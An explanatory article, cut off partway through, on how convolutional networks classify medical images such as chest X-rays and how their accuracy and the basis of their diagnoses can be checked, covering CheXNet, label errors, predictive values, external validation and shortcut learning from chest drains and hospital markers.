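# Medical image classification with convolutional networks and how the basis of a diagnosis can be verified

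## How a convolutional network classifies a medical image

Medical image classification uses software to assign an X-ray, scan, photograph or tissue slide to a diagnostic category. Since the mid-2010s the usual tool has been the convolutional network, a neural network that slides small learned filters over an image and combines their responses into a prediction. The method came from work on everyday photographs. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in Medical Image Analysis* (2025) dates the method's dominance to 2012, when a network called AlexNet did very well on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Within about five years researchers had trained similar networks to screen for diabetic eye disease, sort skin lesions and find cancer in lymph nodes.

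A convolutional network that classifies medical images usually gives a score between 0 and 1 for each disease, without a reason. A doctor who reads "pneumothorax: 0.91" cannot tell from the number which features of the image produced it, and those features are the basis of the diagnosis. They may be signs of the disease itself or of something that often accompanies it, such as a drain that a surgeon has already inserted to treat it. How far anyone can verify the basis depends on how the network computes the score from the pixels.

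### From pixels to a score

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The lung shrinks away from the ribs, and its edge appears on an X-ray as a thin white line. Radiologists look for this line and for a dark area beyond it that lacks the lung's fine vessel markings. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a 121-layer network that scores chest X-rays for pneumothorax and thirteen other findings. The network is old, but its parts are standard, and researchers still use the same design as a baseline for comparison.

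To a computer, an X-ray is a grid of brightness values. The original is about 2000 by 3000 pixels, according to *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the image collection used to train CheXNet. CheXNet works on a copy shrunk to 224 by 224, so each pixel of the copy stands for about 120 pixels of the original. Shrinking the image can erase details such as a faint lung edge before the analysis begins. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2025) compared image sizes across 816,183 chest radiographs. Going from 224 to 512 pixels helped most with small spots and with findings that depend on a boundary, and made little difference for large structures. Going from 512 to 1024 pixels rarely helped.

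The network then runs filters over the grid. A filter is a small block of numbers, and Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional neural networks*, an introduction for radiologists, give 3 by 3 as the typical size. Take a patch five pixels wide and five high, with grey lung on the left (brightness 60), a bright line one pixel wide (110) and dark air on the right (40), and a filter with 2s down the middle and −1s on either side:

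```
patch                    filter         response
60  60  110  40  40      -1  2  -1      -150  360  -210
60  60  110  40  40      -1  2  -1      -150  360  -210
60  60  110  40  40      -1  2  -1      -150  360  -210
60  60  110  40  40
60  60  110  40  40
```

At each position, the network multiplies the nine filter numbers by the nine pixels beneath them and adds up the products. With the filter centred on the line, each row gives −60 + 220 − 40 = 120, for a total of 360. One step to the left, each row gives −60 + 120 − 110 = −50, for a total of −150. One step to the right, the total is −210. A patch of even brightness gives zero. The grid of totals is called a feature map, and this one shows where the image has thin, bright, vertical lines.

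The filter uses the same nine numbers at every position, so it detects a line near the collarbone as readily as one near the diaphragm. It also responds identically to a lung edge, a fold of skin and a plastic tube if the contrast is the same, so only later layers can distinguish them. In a real network, training sets the nine numbers.

A non-linear step follows the filter. It is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, f(x) = max(0, x), which replaces every negative number with zero. The row −150, 360, −210 becomes 0, 360, 0. The network needs this step because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so without it a hundred layers could compute only what a single layer can.

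Pooling then shrinks the map, usually by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block. A block with 0 and 360 in each row becomes a single 360. This halves the map's height and width, and the line can often move by a pixel without changing the result.

The next layer applies its filters to all the feature maps at once, so it can combine them. It also covers a larger area of the input. After one 3 by 3 filter and one round of pooling, a second 3 by 3 filter covers 8 by 8 pixels of the input, and after dozens of layers a single value can depend on most of the chest. A late feature could respond to a thin line with featureless darkness on its outer side, which is close to the sign a radiologist uses, but the design does not guarantee that such a feature will exist.

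CheXNet's last convolutional layer produces 1,024 feature maps, each only 7 by 7. The network averages each map down to one number, a₁ to a₁₀₂₄, and forms a weighted sum:

z = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄a₁₀₂₄

The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts z to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose there were only three features, with averages of 0.8, 0.3 and 1.2, weights of 1.5, −2.0 and 0.9, and b = −1.0. Then z = 1.20 − 0.60 + 1.08 − 1.00 = 0.68, and the pneumothorax score, p, is about 0.66. Each of the other thirteen findings has its own set of weights over the same 1,024 features, so one X-ray can score high for several diseases.

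### Training on labelled images

CheXNet has about 7 million adjustable numbers, and training sets them to make its scores agree with the labels on a large set of images.

The first step is to label the training images, and these labels are less reliable than one might expect. Paying radiologists to label 100,000 X-rays is expensive, so Wang and colleagues extracted labels from the reports that radiologists had already written. Their software searched each report for disease names and discarded mentions that the radiologist had negated or hedged. In a phrase such as "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", a simple pattern search may apply the negation only to the first disease and record pneumothorax as a diagnosis. To avoid such errors, Wang and colleagues wrote rules based on the grammar of the sentence. On reports from another collection, which human annotators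 had labelled, 90% of the software's pneumothorax labels were correct, compared with 32% for an existing tool, and the software found 82% of the reports that did record a pneumothorax.

However, the software found 18 of only 22 such reports, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 60% to 95%. The test also compared the labels with the reports, not with the patients' actual conditions, so a radiologist's mistake passes into the training data. For *PadChest* (Bustos, 2019), a Spanish collection of more than 160,000 images, physicians labeled 27% of the reports by hand and a neural network labeled the rest. This improves the reading of the reports, but mistakes in the reports still enter the training data.

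With labels in hand, the developers need a measure of error. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss. For one image and one disease, where y is 1 if the label is positive and 0 if it is negative,

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

A score of 0.66 gives a loss of 0.42 if the label is positive and 1.08 if it is negative. A score of 0.99 on an image with a negative label gives a loss of 4.6, so confident mistakes add much more to the loss. CheXNet's total loss is the sum of the losses for all fourteen findings. Some diseases are rare in the training data. For example, 2.6% of the images in the first release of Wang's collection carried the pneumothorax label. When a disease is rare, developers often give the positive images extra weight. The extra weight raises the scores, which is one reason a score of 0.66 need not mean a 66% chance of disease.

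Gradient descent does the adjusting. For every number w in the network, the computer works out how the loss would change if w grew slightly, and moves w a small step the other way:

w := w − α · ∂L/∂w

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For a weight in the final sum, the slope is (p − y) times the feature's value. If the label in the example above is positive, the slope for the first weight is (0.66 − 1) × 0.8 = −0.27. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises from 1.50 to about 1.53, so the same image will score a little higher next time. A procedure called backpropagation carries the same calculation back through every layer to the first filters. Rajpurkar and colleagues used a refined version of this rule, processed the images sixteen at a time, and cut the learning rate tenfold whenever progress stalled.

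The label covers the whole image, and nothing in the training procedure identifies the lungs or the location of the disease. Training gives more weight to any pattern that lowers the loss, whether or not a doctor would accept it as a sign of the disease. A shortcut is a pattern that correlates with the diagnosis in the training data but is not a sign of the disease.

With millions of adjustable numbers, a network can also fit chance features of its training images and then do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. Developers therefore divide their data. For the fourteen-disease version of CheXNet, 70% of the images were used for training, 10% for choosing between versions of the network and 20% for the final test, with no patient in more than one group. Yamashita and colleagues warn that "validation" has two meanings. Machine-learning researchers call the second group the validation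 set, while in medicine validation means checking the finished tool. External validation is validation in the medical sense, and it tests a finished classifier on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. CheXNet's final test was not external validation, because its images came from the same collection as the rest.

Most developers start with a network already trained on ImageNet's 1.4 million photographs of everyday things, replace its final layer, and continue training on medical images. This is called transfer learning, and the rationale is that edges and textures are much the same in all kinds of images. Studies disagree on how much accuracy it adds. *Transfusion* (2019) tested it on two large medical tasks and found no significant gain, and small, simple networks did about as well as the standard ones. *HistoTransfer* (2021), however, cites work by Ke and colleagues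 on chest X-rays that found a significant gain from ImageNet weights. The two agree that a network's ranking on photographs does not predict its ranking on medical images. Success on ImageNet is therefore a poor reason to trust a medical classifier, even if ImageNet is a sensible starting point for training it.

### Measuring how often the score is right

To turn a score into a yes or no, someone must pick a threshold, the score above which an image counts as positive. Researchers then compare the result with a reference standard, such as a biopsy, later follow-up or an expert reading. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the classifier calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it calls negative. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The right threshold depends on the purpose. For example, a hospital that wants to catch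 every collapsed lung will accept a number of false alarms that would be too many for a screening programme.

The AUC, or area under the curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Rajpurkar and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.8887 for pneumothorax, which means that the X-ray labelled with a pneumothorax gets the higher score in 89% of such pairs. The AUC is not the share of X-rays the network classifies correctly, and it does not determine where to set the threshold.

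None of these measures answers what a clinician with a positive result wants to know, which is how likely this patient is to have the disease. That is the positive predictive value, and it depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease in the first place:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Take a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and run it on 10,000 patients in two settings.

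| | 1% prevalence | 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 3,000 |
| True positives | 90 | 2,700 |
| False positives | 990 | 700 |
| Positive predictive value | 8.3% | 79.4% |
| Missed cases | 10 | 300 |
| Negative predictive value | 99.9% | 95.5% |

The network is identical in both columns. At 1% prevalence, eleven of every twelve alarms are false, because even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms among 9,900 healthy patients. At 30%, about four in five alarms are real. The negative predictive value, the chance that a patient with a negative result is healthy, falls as prevalence rises. When a tool moves from an emergency department to a screening clinic, its sensitivity and specificity can match the published values while the chance that a positive result is correct falls by a factor of about ten.

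### What the clinician sees

In hospitals the raw score often stays out of sight, and what appears in its place depends on the job.

Triage software changes the order in which radiologists read scans. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, describes a product by the company Aidoc whose clearance covers flagging suspected urgent findings on CT scans of the body. The radiologist sees a flag on the worklist, opens that scan earlier, and reads it as usual. In its January announcement, Aidoc (2026) claimed a mean sensitivity of 97% and a mean specificity of 98% across eleven newly cleared abdominal findings. These are the company's own figures, though it says they come from a study that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed. At these rates, a finding present in one scan out of a hundred would produce about two false flags for each true one. If errors on the eleven findings were independent,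 about a fifth of scans with none of them would still be flagged. The real share is probably lower, since false alarms tend to cluster on the same difficult scans.

Detection software draws marks on the image. This is the oldest commercial use. The FDA approved a system for mammograms in 1998, long before deep networks. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that a recent example, DeepHealth's Chest XRay, detects and locates pneumothorax, lung nodules and other abnormalities. Unlike a flag, a mark gives the radiologist a location to inspect, but a mark in the right place does not prove that the software based it on the lung edge. Some products also describe what they mark. *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances, Making Its Platform the Industry's Most Comprehensive* (2026) says that the company's chest CT tool reports a nodule's texture, calcification,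 diameter and volume, and whether its edge is spiky. A radiologist can check each of these against the scan.

In many countries, two radiologists read each screening mammogram. Software can replace one of them. The other radiologist may see the software's result only after recording an opinion, or only if it differs from that opinion.

In autonomous screening, no clinician reads the image before the result takes effect. Screening for diabetic eye disease can work this way. An assistant photographs the retina, and the software returns an instruction to refer the patient to an eye specialist or repeat the test later. The patient's doctor sees the instruction and perhaps the photograph. With no clinician checking the image, avoiding mistakes depends much more on the threshold and on which patients are screened.

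Companies are now moving towards software that drafts the report itself. In June Aidoc (2026) announced that the FDA had given a "breakthrough" designation to software that writes preliminary report text from chest X-rays. The designation is meant to speed up development and review but does not authorise sale. The radiologist would see sentences written in the usual style of a colleague, and weak evidence may be hardest to notice in that format.

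### Transformers and pretrained encoders

Some of these products are no longer convolutional networks. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes DeepHealth's software as built on a foundation model, and Aidoc uses the same term for its own software. A foundation model is a large network that developers first train on a broad collection of data, often without diagnostic labels, and then adapt to many tasks. Foundation models for images are often vision transformers, which divide the image into small squares and can combine information from all of them starting in the first layer. A convolutional network starts with small areas of the image and combines information from larger areas over successive layers.

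Transformers and convolutional networks perform similarly on chest X-rays. *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model…* (Seelaboyina and Khan, 2026) compares DenseNet121, the convolutional design behind CheXNet, with a small transformer that its developers had pretrained on about 520,000 unlabelled radiographs. With nearly the same training settings, the transformer reached an average AUC of 0.828 over fourteen findings, against 0.805 for DenseNet121. Under different training settings, the transformer fell to 0.798, while DenseNet121 reached 0.808. The networks also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison does not show which of these produced the transformer's lead under the first settings.

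Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues got the opposite ranking when neither network was pretrained on medical images. ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, stayed ahead of a vision transformer of similar size, usually by a point of AUC or less. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) tested DINOv3, an image encoder pretrained on ordinary pictures. It did well on chest X-rays, but on pathology slides it only matched ResNet50, a standard convolutional network from the previous decade. By 2026, transformers and pretrained encoders have joined convolutional networks and in some products replaced them. How developers pretrain and tune a network seems to matter at least as much as its architecture.

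Using a transformer instead of a convolutional network makes less difference to checking a diagnosis than it might seem, because Seelaboyina and Khan's transformer also ends in a new classification layer that turns learned features into fourteen scores.

### Three questions about one score

Anyone with access to CheXNet can print all 1,024 terms of the pneumothorax sum and sort them by size. Taken literally, then, the statement by Shobayo and Saatchi (2025) in *Developments in Deep Learning Artificial Neural Network Techniques for Medical Image Analysis* that convolutional networks give no insight into how they reached a decision is too strong. But the list explains very little. The largest term might belong to feature 611, which is whatever combination of lines, textures and shadows happened to lower the loss. That feature has no name and may respond to several unrelated things. None of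 the 1,024 features has to match a sign that a doctor knows, and larger networks have thousands of such features.

People who ask whether they can trust the score may mean any of three different things.

The basis of a diagnosis is whatever in the particular image led the network to produce its output. Someone could investigate it by experiment, for example by erasing a drain from an X-ray and running the network again. The basis may be bad even when the diagnosis is correct.

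To measure how often such outputs are right, researchers compare them with a reference standard for a large group of patients and count the matches. Collecting this performance evidence doesn't require knowing the basis of the outputs. The evidence holds for patients like those tested, but may not hold for others. If most of the pneumothorax patients in a hospital's archive already had chest drains, a network that relied on drains would do well there but fail on newly arrived patients, who have no drain yet and most need the diagnosis.

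To check this patient's diagnosis, a clinician can look for the lung edge herself, compare an earlier X-ray or order a CT scan. Any of these may settle whether the lung has collapsed, but none of them reveals what the network used. In Rajpurkar and colleagues' example of a correct pneumothorax result, the image shows both a collapsed right lung and a chest tube. According to the caption, the network detected the abnormal lung. A radiologist can confirm that the lung is abnormal, but agreement on the diagnosis cannot show whether the lung or the tube raised the score.

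## Accuracy studies on stored images

Most evidence of how well medical classifiers perform comes from retrospective studies, which use images that hospitals already have. These studies can cover thousands of patients quickly and put none of them at risk, because doctors have already made the decisions about their care. Four retrospective studies, published between 2016 and 2020, did much to establish the idea that a network could match a specialist.

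### Four well-known studies

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, and screening programmes look for it in photographs of the back of the eye. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a network on 128,175 such photographs from the United States and India. Eye doctors from a panel of 54 had graded each photograph three to seven times. The network was trained to detect disease bad enough to refer, which meant moderate or worse retinopathy, or signs of swelling near the centre of the retina.

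The team chose two thresholds before the final test, one for high specificity and one for the high sensitivity that screening needs. They then ran the network on two new collections. EyePACS-1 came from an American screening network that had also supplied training photographs, while Messidor-2 came from three French hospitals not involved in the training. The reference standard was the majority vote of seven or eight ophthalmologists.

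| | EyePACS-1 | Messidor-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradable photographs | 8,788 | 1,745 |
| AUC | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| High-specificity threshold: sensitivity / specificity | 90.3% / 98.1% | 87.0% / 98.5% |
| High-sensitivity threshold: sensitivity / specificity | 97.5% / 93.4% | 96.1% / 93.9% |

The French results count as external validation, and they are barely lower than the American ones. However, the table covers only photographs that the ophthalmologists considered clear enough to grade. The team excluded 1,158 ungradable photographs from EyePACS-1, but a clinic still has to decide how to handle such patients. When Gulshan and colleagues counted an ungradable photograph as a reason for referral, specificity at the high-sensitivity threshold fell from 93.4% to 84.0%, so the rate of false alarms more than doubled.

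*Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva et al., 2017) compared a network trained on about 129,000 images of skin disease with 21 dermatologists. The network distinguished cancers from harmless growths about as well as the dermatologists did. The reference standard was biopsy results, which are more reliable than a vote of experts. But doctors only biopsy growths that already worry them, so the test is weak evidence of how the network would perform on the ordinary moles a person might photograph at home.

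Rajpurkar and colleagues claimed more for CheXNet, namely that it was better than radiologists at detecting pneumonia. Four Stanford radiologists independently labelled 420 X-rays, and no laboratory test or follow-up settled who was right. Counting CheXNet's output, each image had five labels, and the researchers marked each reader against the other four. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (another name for positive predictive value) with recall (another name for sensitivity):

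F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

CheXNet scored 0.435 and the four radiologists averaged 0.387. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.005 to 0.084, barely excluding zero. A 2017 Stanford Medicine news article, *algorithm can diagnose pneumonia better than radiologists*, reported that CheXNet had outperformed the radiologists, but in the paper's results one of them scored 0.442, slightly higher than the network.

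All of these scores are low. A reader with an F1 of 0.387 might find 39% of the cases that a colleague calls pneumonia, and the colleague might agree with 39% of the reader's positive calls. The radiologists often disagreed with each other, so beating their average meant agreeing slightly more often with a divided group. The scoring rule also lowered a radiologist's score for disagreeing with CheXNet. The project page of the Stanford ML Group, where the team worked, gives a different rule, which treats the majority vote of three radiologists as the truth. The readers had no patient history or side view of the chest, although Rajpurkar and colleagues cite evidence that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need the side view.

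### The dispute over CheXNet's labels

In *Exploring large-scale public medical image datasets* (2020), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner compared CheXNet's training labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports, with the X-rays. The positive labels matched the visible findings less often than the dataset's creators had reported, mostly by 10% to 30%.

Networks tolerate random label errors fairly well because the errors don't pull the weights in any consistent direction. Oakden-Rayner (2021), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, points out that medical label errors are often systematic, and that systematic errors do more damage. Suppose radiologists tend not to mention a small effusion when the patient has something worse. The label "no effusion" then correlates with severe illness, and the network learns that correlation.

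This criticism applies only partly to the pneumonia comparison, because the four radiologists labelled its test images afresh. It does apply to CheXNet's AUCs for fourteen diseases, because their test labels came from the same software as the training labels. A network that reproduced the software's mistakes would therefore have scored higher.

Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* (2019) describes a partial remedy. The team still used software to label more than 560,000 training X-rays, but also had radiologists look at about 37,000 images directly. For the final test, a panel of radiologists agreed on the labels, and the networks matched four other radiologists on all four findings tested. The team released the panel's labels for the public images.

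It makes sense for experts to concentrate on grading the images used to measure performance. Gulshan and colleagues found that extra grades for each training photograph did not improve performance. But when they chose between versions of the network using images with one grade each, instead of an average of 4.5 grades per image, performance fell by 36%.

### The dispute over McKinney's code

*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020) tested a system on mammograms from Britain and the United States, using biopsies and later follow-up as the reference standard. Compared with the radiologists' original decisions, the system reduced false positives by 1.2 percentage points in Britain and 5.7 in the United States, and missed cancers by 2.7 and 9.4 points respectively.

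McKinney's team at Google did not release its code. Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) objected in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* that nobody else could check the result. The system combined three networks, and McKinney's paper omitted basic settings such as the learning rate for two of them. Haibe-Kains and colleagues argued that without the code and the trained model, the paper amounted to "a promotion of a closed technology".

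McKinney's team replied that any researcher could apply for access to the British images, and that another group had already published results on them. The American images belonged to a hospital system, so the team had no right to share them. They published the missing settings in an addendum. Most of the code built on software Google had already made public, and the rest, they said, was of little use outside the company. They argued against releasing the trained model because people might misuse an unregulated medical device, and attackers might extract information about the patients in the training data.

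The addendum addresses the complaint about settings, but the original result still can't be checked. A researcher who follows the written description will train a different network, and its accuracy is weak evidence about the accuracy of McKinney's network. The worry about misuse is a good reason not to put the model on a public website, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a few independent testers. Haibe-Kains and colleagues had proposed a similar arrangement for restricted data, in which a small number of trained investigators would get access.

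### Pooled results and tests at other hospitals

*A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases from medical imaging* (Liu et al., 2019) reviewed 82 studies, of which only 14 had tested networks and clinicians on the same patients from outside the training data. In those 14, pooled sensitivity was 87.0% for the networks and 86.4% for the clinicians, and pooled specificity was 92.5% for the networks and 90.5% for the clinicians. The review used the most accurate result from each study, which may overstate the accuracy of both groups. The results suggest that networks and clinicians are about equally accurate on stored images, but they come from about a sixth of the studies reviewed.

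Accuracy usually falls when a classifier moves to another hospital. In *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review of more than 500 studies, 44% of the studies took their data from a single hospital and only 31% included external validation. In the 77 cases that allowed a direct comparison of internal and external results, performance fell by 6% on average, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* cites another review, in which 80% of algorithms did worse on external data and 24% lost more than 10%.

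When AUC falls by a few points, performance at the classification threshold can change much more. *Efficacy of a comprehensive binary classification model* describes a network for detecting significant lesions in capsule endoscopy images. Its developers kept the threshold at 0.5 throughout.

| | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 80,000 | 256,591 |
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.922 |
| Sensitivity | 97.2% | 89.7% |
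| Specificity | 98.7% | 76.0% |

The AUC was still fairly high at 0.922, but the share of normal images wrongly flagged rose from 1.3% to 24%. One likely reason is that normal images from the new source generally received higher scores. The network could then still rank most lesions above most normal images, even though many normal images crossed a threshold that had worked for the old source.

The result of a single external test may also be misleadingly good or bad. *Discrimination of ground‐glass nodular lung adenocarcinoma pathological subtypes via transfer learning* tested a lung cancer classifier on several external sets of scans, and the classifier did significantly better on one set than on another. Testing on only the easier set would have made the classifier appear to generalize better.

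Recent reviews of single diseases suggest that these problems persist. *Artificial intelligence, explainable deep learning, and generative models for osteoporosis* covers 58 studies of bone disease, of which only eight reported directly comparable AUCs. The reviewers chose not to pool even those eight, because the studies used different disease definitions, reference standards, and kinds of validation. The median AUC from internal validation was 0.94, but these differences make it hard to interpret.

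*Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of research on a cancer of the eye, found little or no loss of accuracy at outside hospitals. Three of its studies included external validation. In the one that tested image-based networks on an independent group of patients, the AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.931. The reviewers suggest that growths may have turned cancerous at different rates in the two groups. If so, the increase reflects a difference between the patients and isn't evidence that the network works better than its developers thought.

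### Why a random split can miss a shortcut

Developers usually draw their test patients at random from the same archive as their training patients, as Rajpurkar and colleagues did. This exposes overfitting but not reliance on a shortcut, because the shortcut appears at the same rate in the test images as in the training images.

Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, which prints a small mark in the corner of the image. The mark appears on the images of 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others. Suppose also that a classifier responds only to this mark.

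| Test images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split at hospital A | 80% | 90% | 0.85 |
| Hospital B, where half of all patients have the mark, sick or not | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Hospital C, with the same machine and habits as A | 80% | 90% | 0.85 |

The classifier looks useful at hospital A, and a test set ten times larger would not reveal the problem, since it would only measure the 80% accuracy more precisely. The problem shows up at hospital B, because the mark there is unrelated to pneumonia. Hospital C is an external site, yet the classifier passes the test there without using the lungs.

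A real network would probably combine signs of disease with shortcuts, so its accuracy would fall only part of the way, as it did for the pneumonia networks that Zech and colleagues tested across hospitals. Researchers also couldn't infer the cause from the fall alone, because Hospital B might have older scanners, milder cases or radiologists who define pneumonia differently.

A test on images from outside hospitals is stronger if the hospitals are chosen for their differences. Gulshan and colleagues used photographs from hundreds of clinics and several makes of camera, partly to reduce the risk that the network relied on quirks of the equipment. They also found nearly the same accuracy for dilated and undilated pupils. These results are good evidence that the network did not rely on the camera or on pupil dilation, but they do not rule out a shortcut common to all the clinics. The team acknowledged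 that the exact features the network used were "still unknown".

### Case mix, reference standards and averages

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on how difficult the cases are. Spectrum bias is the error that arises when the mix of mild, severe and look-alike cases in a study differs from the mix in practice. About 90% of the EyePACS-1 photographs without referable disease showed no retinopathy, and most of the rest showed mild retinopathy, which is easier to mistake for referable disease. Suppose a classifier has a specificity of 99% on photographs with no retinopathy and 90% on those with mild retinopathy. Its overall specificity is 98.1% when 10% of the patients without referable disease have mild retinopathy, but 94.5% in a clinic where half of them do.

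The difficulty of the images also affects human readers' scores. For the study based on the Royal College of Radiologists' examination, researchers set ten mock examinations for 26 radiologists who had recently passed the real one. On average, the radiologists passed four of the ten. The researchers concluded that their 300 X-rays were almost certainly harder than those in the real examination. A raw score on such a set therefore depends as much on the difficulty of the X-rays as on the reader's skill.

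Errors in the reference standard can make a classifier look worse or better than it is. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the panel that sets the reference standard misses 10 of them and labels 18 healthy people as ill, the panel will count 108 positives. A perfect classifier would flag only 90 of those 108, so its measured sensitivity would be 83%. A classifier that had learned to repeat the panel's errors would score higher while misdiagnosing more patients.

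In the study by Gulshan and colleagues, all eight ophthalmologists agreed on only 19.6% of the EyePACS-1 photographs that the majority judged referable. The researchers warned that their network might do less well on subtle signs that most of the panel would miss. They also called for a further test against a reference standard that did not come from experts who had helped develop the network.

An average can hide a group of patients for whom the classifier fails. If a classifier finds 95% of 900 common cases and 45% of 100 unusual ones, its overall sensitivity is still 90%. The AUC hides even more detail because it also averages over thresholds that no hospital would choose. *Nuances of interpreting X-ray analysis by deep learning* criticises the habit of comparing chest X-ray networks by AUC alone, which it says offers little clinical insight.

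### What a buyer or regulator could ask for

A hospital that is considering a product should first ask whether the developer locked the model, meaning that nobody changed it, even to improve it, between the test and the sale. Condon, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2021) found that an openly available mammography network did worse in their replication, and that retraining it on local data recovered some of the loss. Retraining may well be the right response, but it produces a different classifier, which needs its own test on images not used in the retraining.

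The test should use images from several outside sites that differ in their scanners, patients and working practices, and the developer should have had no access to those images beforehand. If a team adjusts the network after seeing the outside results and tests it again at the same hospitals, those hospitals' images have in effect become development data. The study should also account for every image left out, including blurred ones.

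The developer should state the threshold and fix it before the test, as Gulshan and colleagues did. Sensitivity and specificity at that threshold are more useful to a hospital than the AUC, and they can diverge far from it, as the results from the swallowed camera show.

Results for subgroups need confidence intervals because the groups are often small. If a classifier finds 36 of 40 cancers in women under 50, its sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 76% to 97%. With 360 of 400, the interval narrows to about 87% to 93%. In EyePACS-1, only about 150 photographs showed severe or worse retinopathy. At the high-specificity threshold, the network's sensitivity for these cases was 84.0%, with an interval from 75.3% to 90.6%, so the true rate could be as low as three in four or as high as nine in ten.

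Haibe-Kains and colleagues also suggest asking developers who must keep patient images private to release the model's prediction and the reference label for each image. If the predictions include the raw scores, a hospital's statistician could try a different threshold and recalculate the predictive values for local prevalence without the images or the code.

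## Audits that found networks using the wrong cues

Shortcut learning happens when a network learns to rely on a cue that often accompanies a disease in the training images instead of on signs of the disease itself. The standard example is a network that identifies collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them, because a plastic tube is much easier to detect than the thin edge of a collapsed lung.

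### A drain detector that looks accurate

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 X-rays, 160 of the 200 patients with a pneumothorax have a drain. Of the 800 others, 8 have one, perhaps to remove fluid. A hypothetical classifier ignores the lungs and labels an image positive whenever it contains a drain.

| | Drain (called positive) | No drain (called negative) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 160 | 40 | 200 |
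| No pneumothorax | 8 | 792 | 800 |

The classifier's sensitivity is 160/200, or 80%, and its specificity is 792/800, or 99%. It raises 168 alarms, of which 95% are correct. Its AUC is 0.895, slightly higher than the 0.8887 that Rajpurkar and colleagues reported for CheXNet.

Yet the classifier finds none of the 40 patients without a drain, who most need the diagnosis. The error is systematic, so running the classifier again won't help. A radiologist who misses one collapsed lung may catch the next, but this classifier will miss every untreated patient. Untreated patients get the same low scores as healthy ones, so the error can't be detected from the scores. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, sensitivity would fall from 80% to zero.

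A real network showed a milder version of this pattern. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a copy of CheXNet trained by another researcher. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. He then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set by whether they showed a drain, and 80% did. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for patients without. Its positive predictive value was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without.

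The invented drain detector would have an AUC of 0.995 for the treated patients and 0.495 for the untreated ones, if each group is compared with the same 800 others. The real network scored higher than 0.495 on untreated patients, so it had probably also learned something about lungs.

The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't prove that the network used drains. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a drain, and small ones are harder to see, so a network that looked only at the lungs might also do worse on untreated patients. A hospital that wants to find untreated patients has reason to worry whatever the cause, but developers need to know the cause to fix the network. Higher-resolution images might help with small pneumothoraces but would do little about reliance on drains.

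Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use "hidden stratification" to describe subgroups that the labels don't distinguish and on which a network's accuracy can differ greatly. A network can perform badly on a hidden subgroup without using a shortcut. In one test, a hip fracture network had a sensitivity of 98.1% overall but 90.0% for the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% for 81 fractures of a less common type.

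### Reading a cue and using it

A network may be able to detect a cue in an image without using it for the diagnosis. Audits often show only that the network can detect the cue, which is much easier than showing that it uses the cue.

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

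The researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

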